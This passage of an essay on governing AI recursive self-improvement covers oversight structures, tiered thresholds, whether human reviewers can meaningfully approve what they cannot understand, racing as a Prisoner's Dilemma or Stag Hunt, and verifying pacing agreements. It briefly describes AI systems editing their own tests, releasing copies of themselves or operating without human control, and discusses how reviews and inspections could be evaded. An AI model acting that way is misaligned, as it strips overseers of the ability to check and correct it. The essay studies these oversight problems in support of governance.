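| Who can restart it? | The company | Depends on who stopped it | Only the outside panel |
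| When may a successor follow? | When the company chooses | After a fixed wait, if safety has kept up | After a person approves it |

Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. They concluded that it would stop three of them before they took effect. That is a fairly modest result, given that the test assumed every monitor would work and every official would respond, and that the designers judged it themselves. But they deserve credit for reporting a test that their design didn't fully pass. The plan would also need a law, since few companies would volunteer to let a competitor's model inspect their research.

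Both plans assume that someone can recognise when ordinary research becomes self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Setting thresholds by configuration means considering how a company has arranged the work as well as how capable its model is. A moderately capable model that writes, tests and approves its own changes could need more oversight than a stronger one whose changes people review.

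Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title means "When AI starts to build itself", applies a similar idea. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their rules on capabilities and catastrophic risks without controlling the separate parts of the loop, and suggests five levels:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra rules.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal has to run in isolation and keep logs.
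3. AI that forms hypotheses and changes its own structure has limited resources and must pass outside tests.
4. AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full RSI is banned without supervision, and every experiment needs an international assessment.

No single system would be allowed to control every stage, and people would approve all major changes. This avoids having to choose one number, such as an acceleration factor of 2. But a large company probably has projects at several levels at once, and engineers would have an incentive to describe level 4 work as level 3.

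### Approving what nobody understands

All these proposals rely on human approval at some point, which may mean very little if the reviewers can't follow what they are approving. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that theories of governance assume the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. Existing institutions can cope with differences in ability only when the gaps are limited. For example, a minister who can't design a reactor can still ask two engineers who disagree and follow most of the argument.

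Conitzer compares the worst case, in which AI is far ahead of people, to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell its owners whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but that doesn't help them choose a country. He is not sure AI will ever get that far ahead, but he doesn't know how anyone could show that it won't. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (OpenAI) lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's aims. People could remain in the loop as the dog remains part of the family, without being able to help with the important decisions.

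Reviewers don't have to understand everything about a system to check whether a change would let it edit its own tests, spend more money or release a copy of itself. They can also refuse whatever they don't understand. If the developer has to make the case for a successor, as Ginns and colleagues propose, the case fails if reviewers can't understand it. This keeps the approval meaningful, but it also means turning down some good models, perhaps many.

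A regulator could test how meaningful the approvals are by planting flawed cases among the real ones. Review is useful if it catches nine out of ten of them and nearly worthless if it catches two. The test would be too easy if an advanced AI makes subtler mistakes than the planted ones, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one. It would still expose reviewers who approve everything.

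### When rivals may not stop

A company that stops may let a competitor overtake it. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week pause is a serious disadvantage. People often call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Conitzer asks when that description is accurate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

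He considers two players who each choose whether to start RSI. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. Each project also does expected damage $r$ to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, one player's results are:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| **Hold back** | $-r$ | $0$ |

A player gains $1-r$ by starting, whatever the other does, so each does better to start if $r$ is below 1 and to hold back if it is above 1. Both would prefer that nobody started if $r$ is above ½. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when $r$ is between ½ and 1. When $r$ is ¼, both players start and are better off than if neither had. When $r$ is 1.5, neither has a reason to start, whether or not the other does.

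However, a second project may not add to the damage, because RSI may either destroy civilisation or not, regardless of who starts it. In that case, each player gets $1-r$ when both start. With $r$ at 1.5, a player should hold back if they expect the other to, but might as well start if they expect the other to start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where if one is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark.

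He thinks the truth is probably in between. If the second project adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when $r$ is between ⅔ and 1 and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. When $r$ is above 2, neither player should start even if the other does.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement has to penalize cheating. With $r$ at ¾ and damage that adds up, each side gains ¼ by cheating, so the expected penalty has to be larger than ¼. A penalty of 1 would be enough if inspectors caught more than a quarter of cheats. In the Stag Hunt, reassurance may be enough, because nobody wants to cheat on a partner who is keeping the agreement. When the damage doesn't add up at all, a player should hold back if the chance that the other will hold back is above $1/r$. That threshold is two-thirds when $r$ is 1.5, but only a tenth when $r$ is 10. Someone who thinks RSI is extremely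 dangerous therefore can't easily justify starting it by saying that a rival probably will.

In the model, the players agree about $r$, which may be its least realistic feature. A company that puts $r$ at ¼ will start RSI no matter what its rivals promise, and will see a treaty as a way of holding it back. Conitzer also treats starting RSI as a yes-or-no choice, though he notes that people could make it one by agreeing on a clear red line. He thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to call RSI safe.

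Governments are at an early stage of trying to change how they compete over AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the British prime minister has called for an urgent international agreement. Amodei mentions a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. The hotline might reassure each side a little, but it doesn't let either inspect the other.

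### Checking that a company has slowed down

Any agreement among rivals depends on verification, but no accepted method exists for showing that a training process is not improving itself beyond some limit. An appeal published in September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing that third parties could verify, on the grounds that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Chen and colleagues say the least-developed part of research on self-improvement is measurement good enough for governance. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers they surveyed were mainly about the theory, limits or safety of self-improvement.

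Electricity and chips are the easiest things to inspect, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its power supply has a meter. But a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, test a model for safety or train its successor, and the meter reading is much the same for each. A cap on computing power also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the recent pace of improvement, a company could do about nine times as much under the same cap after two years. If self-improvement sped up, the cap would weaken faster at the time it mattered most.

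Rules about the purpose of the work are harder to check. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff may use a new model to make AI safer but not to make it more capable. If the model found a way to make training more stable, that could reduce unpredictable behaviour, but it could also let the company train a larger model next month. An inspector, possibly helped by an AI, would have to decide which purpose the work was for.

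Inspectors can check a sample of the jobs on a company's computers. If 20 of 1,000 jobs break the rules, an inspector who examines 100 at random has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. In Conitzer's dilemma, even a fairly small penalty would then be enough to deter cheating. But the list of jobs has to be complete, and the inspector has to recognise a forbidden job. Keeping a copy of the records outside the company, as Ginns and colleagues suggest, helps ensure the list is complete. Recognising a forbidden job is harder and so far depends on judgement. Inspectors could probably catch a company that ignored a required wait altogether long before they could catch one that stretched the definition of safety work.

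### Who writes the rules

The most prominent plan for slowing AI down comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of this before.

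Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he wants regulation. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. Unlike Sacks's charge, which is a reason to be suspicious of new rules, Karpf's is a reason to have rules that the companies don't control.

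Some of the plan's contents weigh against the charge of regulatory capture. A wait would set back the company with the best model the most, since it would have to leave the most useful research assistant idle, and smaller companies are exempt. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to propose. But rules that block models above a certain level could keep a challenger from catching up, and companies could benefit greatly from influencing who sets the levels and licenses the testers. Those details would be better evidence for judging the charge than anyone's motives.

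In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform and more effort on society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

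Resilience has a practical advantage over every rule described here, because it doesn't require anyone to detect self-improvement or agree on a threshold. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether the attacker used an older model or a new one that built itself. Resilience also protects people when companies or countries ignore the rules. But it takes time to build, and hospitals replace computer systems over years while frontier models change within months. It is also best suited to damage that people can recover from. Conitzer found conditions such as better cybersecurity worth having but unsatisfying, because they prepare people for a stronger version of today's AI and not for one whose actions they can't understand.
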